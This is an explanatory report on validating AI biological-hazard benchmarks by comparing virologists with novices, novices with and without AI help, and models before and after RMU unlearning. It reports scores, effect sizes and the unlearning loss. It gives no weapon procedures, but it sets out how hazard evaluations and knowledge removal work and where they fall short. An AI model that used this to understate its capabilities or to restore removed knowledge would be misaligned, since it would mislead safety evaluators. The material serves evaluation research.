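# Known-groups validation of AI hazard benchmarks

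## What a known-groups test is

A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to estimate whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes run them to get some idea of how much a model that helps a biologist rescue a failed experiment might also help an attacker.

Known-groups validation checks whether a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A researcher gives the test to two groups that independent evidence shows differ in that ability, such as virologists and people with no training in biology. If the virologists do not score higher, something is wrong, quite possibly with the test. Psychologists developed the method for attitudes, anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. An AI model's ability to assist an attack is similarly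 hard to observe directly.

### The benchmarks

A few tests recur in work on biological hazards. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions mostly test knowledge.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, built the test from problems that virologists had encountered in the lab, and dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a newer AI model, lists 279, of which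 172 need images, so two VCT scores may come from different sets of questions.

VCT has two related tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers methods and troubleshooting for pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), also from SecureBio, has 200 questions on everyday molecular biology techniques, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model. In the multiple-response form of all three tests, the person or model must select every true statement from a list, which is much harder than choosing one of four answers.

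World Class Biology consists of research problems that have up to five parts and require short written answers. LAB-Bench is a broad set of multiple-choice questions on practical biology research, from reading figures to handling DNA sequences. ProtocolQA is the part of LAB-Bench about faults in laboratory protocols.

None of these tests requires test-takers to explain how to make a weapon. SecureBio excluded a small amount of virology from VCT because it judged the material too hazardous. It also states that the test does not measure hazard itself, since laboratories use every technique in it for beneficial work. If the tests work, they measure an ability that an attacker would also need.

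### Why real attacks cannot serve as the standard

The most direct way to validate a test is to compare its scores with the outcome it should predict. For example, an employer who gives applicants a block puzzle can check a year later whether those who scored higher turned out to be better workers. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls this criterion-oriented validation. The criterion is the outcome the tester cares about, and it can be measured after the test (predictive validity) or at about the same time (concurrent validity).

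The criterion for a hazard benchmark would be attacks. A researcher would need enough of them, with and without AI help, to see whether the models used in successful attacks had scored higher. Biological attacks that cause mass casualties are far too rare for that, and nobody is allowed to stage one for research. The problem is permanent because effective safeguards reduce the number of outcomes that can be compared with the scores.

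Even the relevant knowledge is hard to test openly, because a public list of questions about how to build a weapon would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. They also tested two open models on 122 biology questions that were closer to the dangerous knowledge, which they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models. This is decent evidence that the public questions track the withheld ones. But both sets are written tests, and Cronbach and Meehl argue that a correlation between two such tests shows only that they have some common factor.

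Laboratory studies with human participants come closer to the outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of AI help for novices, describes the link between benchmark scores and performance in a physical laboratory as understudied. Such trials are slow, and they still stop well short of an attack.

Psychologists faced the same gap. No outcome is the same thing as anxiety, so they could not check an anxiety questionnaire against one. Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation. A construct is an attribute that the tester assumes people have and show in their test performance. The researcher works out what else should be true if the test measures the construct, then checks whether it is. Cronbach and Meehl call for this method whenever no outcome, and no agreed body of content, is fully adequate to define the thing measured,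 which is the case for hazard benchmarks.

### The method

The first validation procedure that Cronbach and Meehl describe is to check whether groups expected to differ on an attribute score differently on a test of it. Their example is a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church, which Thurstone and Chave validated by showing that church members and people who did not attend church scored differently. Churchgoing is an imperfect sign of the attitude, since some people attend out of habit and some believers stay at home. But if the two groups had scored alike, it would have been hard to keep trusting the questionnaire. Hattie and Cooksey took up the same procedure in 1984 under its current name, the known-groups method.

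The researcher predicts which group should score higher and explains why, then gives both groups the same test under the same conditions and compares their scores. The two groups' scores should overlap. Cronbach and Meehl expected only a coarse match between score and group, and regarded too close a match as a bad sign, because a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church that perfectly separated churchgoers from non-churchgoers would be measuring attendance instead.

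If no difference appears, they allow three readings:

- The test does not measure the construct.
- The theory that predicted the difference is wrong.
- The experiment did not test the prediction properly.

A badly chosen group can cause problems under either of the last two. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, which concerns examiners who compare marks such as fingerprints, states that if a test fails to separate experts from novices, either the test is poor or the experts are not really experts. The result alone does not show which explanation is correct.

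Researchers state the prediction beforehand because they can choose what to blame for a null result. A researcher who dislikes the result can always decide afterwards that the virologists were the wrong group to test. Cronbach and Meehl allow such a revision, but they require fresh data before anyone relies on it.

### Why failure is more informative than success

A test can separate the groups as expected without measuring the intended skill. In *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, Cook and Hatala (2016) imagine a suturing test that actually measures only sterile technique. Senior doctors would still outscore medical students, because they are better at both, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the test measures suturing. Virologists likewise differ from novices in more than virology. They have spent longer at university, read technical English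 more easily, and know more general biology. Any of these differences could produce a gap in scores.

Failing a known-groups test is stronger evidence than passing one, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a new benchmark measures practical virology skill and that it measures something else. If it measures the skill, virologists will outscore novices 95% of the time. They will still do so 80% of the time if it measures something else, because virologists have more of most things a science test might measure. By Bayes' rule, seeing the expected gap raises the researcher's confidence that the benchmark measures the skill from 50% to 54%, while seeing no gap lowers it to 20%.

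People run the comparison mostly because it is easy. Cook and Hatala discuss 417 studies of simulation-based assessment in medicine. Of these, 306 compared experts with novices, and 138 of those 306 offered no other evidence of validity. Cook and Hatala advise treating such comparisons as most interesting when they fail to show the expected difference.

A failure to separate the groups also needs scrutiny, because a test so hard that everyone fails, or so easy that everyone passes, can't reveal real differences between them.

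Successful predictions are stronger evidence when no single rival explanation could account for all of them. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to correct predictions about very different things than to similar ones. For example, general education may explain why virologists beat novices, but not why a model loses points on virology, and little else, after researchers remove its virology knowledge.

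### The groups available for AI

When a known-groups test sorts people by training, the reference group, whose ability the researcher takes as known, consists of credentialed specialists and novices. Each study sets its own criteria for both labels. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged nearly six years. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, based on participants' own reports.

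**Weakened models.** Researchers can make an unlearned model by training a finished model further so that it loses knowledge of a chosen subject, or a data-filtered model by removing documents on the subject before training. This has an advantage over comparing people, because the researcher causes the difference and can keep a near-identical model for comparison. Cronbach and Meehl cite a precedent from psychology. Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and he took this as a sign that the maze measured planning. The comparison can't help validate a benchmark if a lower score on that same benchmark is the only evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

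**Strengthened models.** A domain-fine-tuned model has had extra training in the field that the benchmark covers, and should score higher. Li and colleagues point out that users may put hazardous knowledge back into a model this way. A helpful-only model does not refuse requests, so its scores reflect ability without the effect of unwillingness. On one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as zero, so an able model that declined to answer would have looked incapable. Extra training raises the same concern as coaching pupils for a test of intellectual ability. If coaching improves their schoolwork, their scores on a sound test should rise too, but if only the scores rise, the test is at fault.

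Newer models should outscore older ones, so one known-groups test compares models by release date. There is plenty of data for this. SecureBio's public dashboard has more than three years of results for models from nine companies, all run through one standardised procedure. But newer models are better at almost everything, so the gap is weak evidence that a benchmark measures any particular ability. Early intelligence tests had a similar problem with age. Their makers first chose items that older children answered correctly more often, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an item that tracked age almost perfectly.

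### Measuring the separation

Researchers should report how much the two groups differ, as well as the fact that they differ. This is the first step in a known-groups test toward what Cronbach and Meehl wanted, which was for researchers to state the degree of validity as definitely as they could.

The simplest measure is the difference in means: the average score of the high group minus that of the low group, in percentage points. It takes no account of how much people within each group vary. Cohen's d does, by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

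d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two means, and s pools the spreads of the two groups. With n₁ and n₂ members and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

s = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* treats these values as arbitrary and recommends comparing d with other results in the same field.

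A more intuitive figure is the chance that a random member of the high group outscores a random member of the low group. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread s, the gap between two randomly drawn people also follows a normal curve, with mean d × s and standard deviation √2 × s. The chance that this gap is above zero is therefore

P = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. A result of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means no overlap. Scores on hard tests often bunch near zero, and the formula then misleads. It is safer to count: take every possible pair of one expert and one novice, set aside the ties, and work out the share in which the expert did better. *Not normal*, a simulation study of skewed psychological data, gives both versions.

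The odds ratio suits answers that are either right or wrong. The odds of a correct answer are p / (1 − p), where p is the proportion correct, and the odds ratio is the high group's odds divided by the low group's. It is easy to misread as a ratio of accuracies. Zhang and colleagues measured uplift, the improvement that AI help brings over ordinary resources, by comparing novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. They report that the novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a ratio of roughly three and a half.

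Suppose twenty virologists average 46% on a benchmark and twenty novices average 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 points in each group. The difference in means is 18 points, so d is 18 / 12 = 1.5. The chance that a random virologist outscores a random novice is Φ(1.06), about 86%. The odds of a correct answer are 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85 for the virologists and 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 for the novices, which gives an odds ratio of 2.2. If the standard deviation in each group were 24 points instead, the difference in means and the odds ratio would not change, but d would fall to 0.75 and the chance to 70%.

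With altered models there is often just one model on each side, the original and the changed copy, and so no spread among members from which to calculate d. The researcher has two scores and needs to know whether the change was specific to the hazardous subject. Selectivity measures this by setting the change in the hazard score against the change in a general-ability score:

selectivity = (hazard before − hazard after) − (general before − general after)

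Here are three altered copies of one model, again with invented scores in per cent:

| Copy | Hazard, before → after | General, before → after | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: knowledge removed | 70 → 40 | 60 → 55 | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| B: knowledge removed clumsily | 70 → 40 | 60 → 33 | 30 − 27 = 3 |
| C: extra training in the field | 70 → 80 | 60 → 61 | −10 − (−1) = −9 |

Copies A and B both lose 30 points on the hazard benchmark. Copy A's loss is largely confined to the hazardous subject, as one would expect if the benchmark measures knowledge of that subject. Copy B is a damaged model, and almost any test would have detected the damage. For a strengthened model such as copy C, the sign is reversed, so a selectivity of −9 means that the hazard score rose nine points more than the general score.

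The formula treats a point on one test as equal to a point on the other, which is rarely quite true, and the result depends on which general test is used. When Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model, its average on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and its score on MMLU's college biology questions barely changed, but its score on the introductory virology questions fell steeply. The removal therefore looks highly selective when compared with the whole of MMLU, but much less so when compared with the virology questions alone.

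## Credentialed experts and novices on the same questions

The simplest known-groups test of a hazard benchmark compares trained specialists with people who have no training in the field. In biology, researchers now have scores for both groups on several of the same tests. SecureBio collected expert baselines by testing credentialed specialists under stated time and resource conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested novices with and without AI models to measure how much the models helped, and the scores without AI provide the novice baseline.

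### Virologists in their own specialties

SecureBio recruited its virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. They averaged almost six years of research experience. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions for VCT, and 322 remained after double-blind review, editing and the trial on non-experts.

Few virologists know the whole field well, so each one in the baseline answered questions matched to their stated areas of expertise. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, had not seen it before, and could use anything except language models and help from colleagues. The experts averaged 22.1%.

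Individual virologists varied widely around that average. SecureBio compared several AI models with each virologist on that virologist's own questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that scored 33.6% on the full test, ranked at the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of the virologists did at least as well. OpenAI's o3, which scored 43.8% on the full test, beat 94% of them. Some of the variation among virologists is probably noise, since each answered only part of the test.

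The *Beam Model Technical Report* quotes similar baselines for SecureBio's other tests. A score of 33% on MBCT, or 31% on HPCT, is above the median for experts who answered questions in their own fields. On World Class Biology, 14% is above the average for biologists with PhDs. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions in the newer version of VCT, so difficulty reading images is unlikely to explain the low scores.

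### Fifty-seven novices

Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and communications, to take the written and multiple-choice tests over two months. A separate cohort of 47 people with STEM backgrounds who could program in Python did the long coding tasks, typically one each.

Unaided novices could search the web but could not use a language model, and had to avoid the AI summaries in Google's results. AI-assisted novices could also use several leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The ten novices in the first cohort switched between these conditions from one task to the next, so the same people produced scores in both conditions. Members of the second cohort stayed in one condition.

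The study used eight benchmarks, including three not yet described in this report. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions. ABC-Bench has coding tasks that include dividing a gene into fragments and programming a laboratory robot. Long-Form Virology is a single design problem in six parts.

| Benchmark | Format | Time limit per task | Tasks | Participants per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
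| VCT | Select all true statements | 1.5 hours | 60 | 2 |
| HPCT | Select all true statements | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| MBCT | Select all true statements | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | Choose one option | 1.5 hours | 28 | 2 |
| World Class Biology | Short written answers | 6 hours | 20 | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Short answer | 4 hours | 18 | 1 |
| ABC-Bench | Coding | 5 hours | 3 | 15 |
| Long-Form Virology | Multi-step design | 13 hours | 1 | 15 |

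Every half hour, participants submitted their best answer so far and said how confident they were in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

On VCT, the experts scored 22.2% and unaided novices scored 5.1%. On HPCT, the experts scored 31.0% and the novices 10.4%. The experts' odds of a correct answer were about 5.3 times the novices' on VCT (0.285 against 0.054) and about 3.9 times on HPCT (0.449 against 0.116).

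Which test separates the groups better depends on the measure. HPCT has the larger difference in means, at 20.6 points against 17.1 for VCT, but VCT has the larger odds ratio. When one group scores close to zero, the odds ratio is very sensitive to small changes in that group's score. Two participants worked on each of the 60 VCT questions, so if the answers were split evenly between the conditions, the lower-scoring group's 5.1% is about three correct answers out of 60. With two correct answers the odds ratio would have been 8.3, and with four, 4.0.

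For three correct answers out of 60, the exact 95% confidence interval is 1% to 14%. This interval is too narrow, because the answers came from only ten people, and answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. If the true figure were 14%, virologists would still score higher, but the odds ratio would be only about 1.8.

### Novices with AI models

With AI help, novices outscored the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline, including VCT, where they scored 27.7%, and HPCT, where they scored 41.3%.

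The exception was MBCT, on which experts scored 32.5% and AI-assisted novices 25.3%. The AI models scored 49.2% on MBCT when they answered alone, so the novices had access to better answers than the ones they submitted. Novices using the models also scored lower than the models alone on LAB-Bench, with 42.2% against 60.5%. On HPCT the novices did about as well as the average model, and on Humanity's Last Exam they scored 27.8%, above the best model's 21.1%.

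These results complicate the known-groups comparison. The ten people in the first cohort had about seven times higher odds of answering a VCT question correctly when they used AI, although their education was the same. This difference is larger than the one between virologists and unaided novices. A high VCT score therefore shows that a person could get good answers, but not that they have training in virology. Whether someone can get good answers is closer to what a hazard benchmark needs to measure.

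The comparison with experts only works if the unaided novices really were unaided. The study's platform logged every use of its own models, but Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that some people used other models elsewhere. They think it unlikely, because most participants on the written tasks were staff working on site for an hourly wage, with no reward for correct answers. The scores support this view, since widespread cheating would have pushed the unaided novices well above 5.1%.

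Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark on which AI help made no clear difference. Unaided novices scored 58.2% and AI-assisted novices 53.4%. The assisted group did better on one of the six parts and worse on three. Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations for a missing difference, and Zhang and colleagues favour a flaw in the experiment. Every participant had been given the published paper that describes the method, so nobody had to find it. Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio, gives the same explanation in its summary.

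The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result, and only a new trial without the paper could test it. Chance could also explain the result, because about 15 people attempted the task, and a trial that small can miss a moderate effect. The instructions to participants also left out a section that counted for three of the ten marking criteria on the last part. This makes the novices' scores hard to compare with those of AI models working alone, which the researchers marked on all ten criteria. It can't explain why the two groups of novices scored alike, since both had the same instructions.

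### Faults in the comparison

The experts and the unaided novices belonged to separate projects, and the two groups differed in more than their training.

Virologists answered questions in their own specialties, while novices answered 60 questions from across the test, so one set may have been harder than the other. The virologists would probably have scored below 22% on VCT as a whole, because they were given questions in their best subjects. Removing questions that non-experts could answer also helps keep novice scores low.

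Novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while experts had at most 30. The extra time favoured the novices, so the gap between the groups might have been wider with equal time.

A novice paid by the hour has little reason to keep trying when stuck on a virology problem. If some novices gave up early, part of the score gap between experts and novices reflects motivation.

Zhang and colleagues relied on participants to report their own novice status. The ten novices who took the written tests included someone with a degree in sociology and kinesiology (the study of human movement) and a psychology student specialising in neuroscience. Both may know some biology, which would narrow the gap between novices and experts. A few participants across the study had tested language models before, which could have helped them only when they had AI.

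The virologists' longer general education could account for part of the gap, as it could in any comparison of experts with novices. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, which validates a medical simulation, repeats an old criticism that the groups in such comparisons also differ in traits unrelated to the skill being tested, such as grey hair.

These faults bias the comparison in different directions, and nobody has measured any of them. Virologists almost certainly do better than untrained people on VCT, but how much better is uncertain.

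*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* shows how to avoid several of these problems. It describes a preregistered experiment with 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 novices of similar age, gender and education. The researchers paired each examiner with a novice and showed both the same 24 pairs of prints, half of them from the same finger. Examiners judged 82.7% correctly and novices 58.8%, an odds ratio of 3.3. This ratio is smaller than the one for VCT, but it is better evidence because neither easier questions nor more schooling can explain it.

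The fingerprint study also showed that novices differed from examiners mainly in rejecting prints that did not match, which novices did 48% of the time and examiners 88%. Their rates for recognising matching prints were closer, at 70% for novices and 77% for examiners. A VCT score can't show this kind of difference, because it does not distinguish a person who selects too many statements from one who selects too few.

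SecureBio could copy this design by giving each virologist's questions to someone with a graduate degree in an unrelated science, with the same time and pay. If virologists still scored much higher, general education would no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

### What a credential certifies

All these comparisons assume that credentialed people have the ability the test is meant to measure. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, examined that assumption in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 professionals in medicine, epidemiology, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. The participants' relevant experience ranged from none to 50 years.

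Participants first rated themselves and each other on how well they would answer questions in their field. They then answered five to ten questions that required numerical estimates of facts. Self-ratings agreed closely with colleagues' ratings, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops. Colleagues also gave higher ratings to people with more experience. But none of the correlations between rating and accuracy was statistically significant, and in two workshops the more highly rated people gave slightly worse first answers.

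This is weaker evidence against credentials than it may appear. Each workshop had between 13 and 25 participants, too few to detect a modest correlation reliably. Estimating a quantity is also a different task from working out why an experiment failed. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their field better than lay people, and their finding is mainly about ranking people who already have some training.

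VCT relies partly on self-assessed expertise, because SecureBio let virologists declare their own specialties. Burgman and colleagues found that people's views of their own expertise matched their reputation much better than their accuracy. A virologist with six years' experience may still give a wrong answer about a method they claim to know. If some of the chosen experts were weak in their declared fields, the true gap between skilled people and novices is larger than the measured one.

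### Why specialists get fewer than a quarter right

Strict marking explains much of why experts scored only 22% in their own field. Each VCT question has between four and ten statements, and misjudging any one of them loses all credit for the question. If a question has six statements and a virologist judges each correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22%. On the same assumptions, a novice who scores 5.1% judges about 61% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

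The calculation shows that a virologist can know a lot about a problem and still receive no credit for it, although real questions vary in length and judgements about one experiment are rarely independent.

Each answer in the answer key is a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. According to SecureBio, virologists normally show the results of a failed experiment to several colleagues, each of whom knows a different technique well, but the baseline rules forbade this. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, average accuracy improved every time after participants saw or discussed each other's answers. The group's average was also about as good as its most respected member's answers, or better. A team of virologists might therefore score well above 22% on VCT.

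Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. Specialists are more likely than novices to know the right answer, and so to lose marks when the key is wrong. Such errors would make the benchmark separate the two groups less well.

An AI model that exceeds the expert baseline has therefore done better than one specialist working alone for half an hour at most, under strict marking. That is a real achievement, but the bar is lower than "expert level" suggests.

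### Chemistry and cybersecurity

There is less human baseline data outside biology. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has private question sets in chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives expert scores of 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. By 2025 the best models exceeded the biology baseline by about 60%, which would put them at roughly 61%.

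These figures don't include novice scores, so they show how models compare with experts but not whether the questions separate experts from anyone else. AISI also defined experts loosely, as people with PhDs in relevant subjects "or equivalent professionals", such as someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may understand biological threats well but have little idea why a cell culture died. If many such people took part, the baseline would be lower than one set by laboratory scientists, and models would have passed it sooner.

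AISI grades its cybersecurity tasks at four levels, from novice to expert, according to the experience a person would need to do them. An apprentice-level task needs less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically needs more than ten. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks.

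This grading resembles a known-groups test, but it relies on an assumption that such a test would check. The levels are useful only if people with more experience succeed more often on the higher-level tasks. To test this, AISI would need to give the same tasks to novices, apprentices and veterans and compare their success rates.

AISI does have some data on human completion times. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that human experts attempted a little over a third of the tasks against the clock, and that experts estimated how long the rest would take. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few of these have a measured time, although they matter most for recent models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in 2026, completed all six on every attempt.

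Measured times are better than guesses, but these come only from experts. A beginner might take much longer on a task that takes an expert six hours, or might be unable to do it at all. AISI also notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily completes others that people find hard, so the order of difficulty might be different for models.

### How the baselines measure up to published standards

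Many AI benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce benchmarks for language models, counted 146 that compare models with people and 305 that do not. Biological hazard benchmarks compare well on this measure.

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) set out more demanding rules for comparing people with algorithms. They want researchers to match the questions as closely as possible, try the test on a few people first, and report how much individuals vary. They cite a claim that an image classifier had beaten human performance, though it had been compared with only one person.

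*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, written after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. At a minimum, a report should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, their scores, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe recruitment, give a margin of error, explain what motivated people to do well, and disclose any difference between the human test and the AI test.

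The novice study meets most of these requirements for its novices. Zhang and colleagues report how many novices took part and their degrees, time limits, resources and pay. For the experts, they report the time and resources allowed but not how many people took each test. This is odd because two of the people who wrote the standard, Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, also worked on the study.

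Low effort is the main problem with novice groups. McCaslin and colleagues recommend strong incentives, such as bonuses for high scores, and warn that a poorly motivated group produces an artificially low baseline. Their concern is with experts, whose low scores would make an AI model look more dangerous than it is. In a known-groups test, unmotivated experts narrow the gap between the groups, while unmotivated novices widen it and make the benchmark look better than it is.

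Baselines also lose detail when other people quote them. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to repeat the full description in their own reports, even when someone else ran the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions that experts answered matched subsets of MBCT and HPCT, an important difference from the AI test, but it does not say how many experts took part, how long they had, or how uncertain their scores are. It also treats 31% on HPCT as above the experts' median, whereas Zhang and colleagues give 31.0% as the experts' score. Such gaps are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found noticeable differences between the standard's requirements and what the companies published.

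Companies may soon have a legitimate reason to leave out human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues allow this when less capable models already score far above experts, because comparing a new model with experts then adds little information. HPCT has probably reached that point, since all 13 models in the Beam report scored at least 48%, while experts scored 31%. But a human baseline is also a check on the test itself, and a benchmark that nobody has tried on both specialists and novices lacks that check no matter how well models score.

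## Models with hazardous knowledge removed after training

Researchers usually create the low group by making a finished model unlearn the hazardous subject, so that it differs from the high group in little but that knowledge. Retraining from scratch without the subject would be more reliable, but few can afford it.

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called CUT together with WMDP, then replaced it with a simpler version called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning).

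### How the method works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses as input. RMU changes the activations at one fairly early layer when the text is hazardous and keeps them about the same when it is ordinary.

For biology, the hazardous text consists of the scientific papers that Li and colleagues used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, although *SHRED* (2026) reports that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge from elsewhere. For cybersecurity, it consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary text comes from Wikipedia.

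The first part of the training objective, the forget loss, applies to the hazardous text:

forget loss = average of ‖a_new − c·u‖²

Here a_new is a token's list of activations in the model being altered, u is a random list of numbers scaled to length one, and c sets the size of the target. The bars and the square mean subtracting the lists entry by entry, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. Because u stays fixed, training moves the activations on all hazardous text away from their old values and towards the same large, meaningless target.

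The retain loss applies to the ordinary text, and compares the activations with those of an untouched copy of the model:

retain loss = average of ‖a_new − a_old‖²

Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to lower a weighted sum:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Suppose each list had only two entries. With c = 6.5 and u = (0.6, 0.8), the target is (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token at (1.0, −0.5) adds 2.9² + 5.7² = 40.9 to the forget loss. An ordinary token that has drifted by 0.1 in one entry adds only 0.01 to the retain loss, but Li and colleagues weight that loss by α = 1,200 for the model Zephyr-7B, so the drift adds 12 to the total loss. Training therefore favours changes that move the lists for hazardous text a long way and barely change the lists for other text.

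CUT steered the model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Further experiments showed that random directions worked just as well, and that the effect came from making the activations larger, which leaves the later layers unable to process them. So the method disrupts the model's handling of virology text, which is not obviously the same as turning an expert into a novice.

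### The drop in scores

The published WMDP has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), down from 4,157 in the first release. Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three open models. The table gives their final scores in per cent. Selectivity is the fall on WMDP-Bio minus the fall on MMLU. A model that guessed would score about 25% on either test.

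| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 32.5 − 1.0 = 31.5 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 44.6 − 2.0 = 42.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 40.8 − 1.1 = 39.7 |

Li and colleagues used CUT and the larger question set for the first release, and got similar results. Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP-Bio and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU, a selectivity of 34.7. Yi-34B fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on WMDP-Bio and from 72.9% to 69.0% on MMLU, a selectivity of 41.5. Changing both the method and the questions moved these figures by about three points at most.

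The effect was smaller for cybersecurity, partly because the models had less knowledge of it to begin with. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, a selectivity of 14.8.

Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. Their selectivity on biology was 13.0 for SCRUB, −3.9 for SSD and −9.2 for LLMU. The negative values mean that the model lost more general ability than hazardous knowledge. LLMU also reduced the model's score for fluent conversation from 7.33 to 1.00. SSD lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 50.2%, which could look like partial forgetting on its own, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 17 points. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which tests newer methods on WMDP, also concludes that a low WMDP score is not enough to show selective forgetting.

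WMDP's chemistry questions are a better control than MMLU because they have the same format and purpose as the biology questions. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on chemistry both before and after RMU. Mixtral's score fell by half a percentage point and Yi-34B's by about three. The altered models could still read and answer WMDP questions, so a general failure at this kind of test can't explain the fall in their biology scores.

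### Collateral loss

On MMLU's introductory virology questions, Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 25.9% and Yi-34B from 57.2% to 22.3%, leaving both at about the level of guessing. Mixtral fell less, from 50.0% to 34.3%. Measured against these questions instead of all of MMLU, selectivity is only 6.0 for Zephyr-7B and 9.7 for Yi-34B.

Scores on college biology fell only slightly, by 4.9 points each for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B and by 1.3 for Mixtral. The removal therefore covered roughly the subject of virology, which is broader than weapons-related knowledge but narrower than biology.

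Cybersecurity shows the same pattern. Zephyr-7B lost 20 points on MMLU's computer security questions, more than the 15.8 it lost on WMDP-Cyber, while its score in college computer science fell by one point. The comparison is a little unfair because the model's WMDP-Cyber score started closer to the 25% expected from guessing and had less room to fall. Of its points above 25%, Zephyr-7B lost 83% on WMDP-Cyber and half on computer security, which is still a heavy loss of harmless knowledge.

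A broad average can hide this kind of damage. Li and colleagues also tried RMU on ordinary academic subjects. When they removed knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B, its accuracy on a set of questions it was still supposed to be able to answer fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, but its average across all of MMLU fell by only about four points.

Li and colleagues attribute the virology loss to the ordinary text, because Wikipedia articles don't indicate which virology the model should keep. They had collected general biology papers for this purpose but left them out because RMU worked better when the two kinds of text were very different. They released the papers for others to use.

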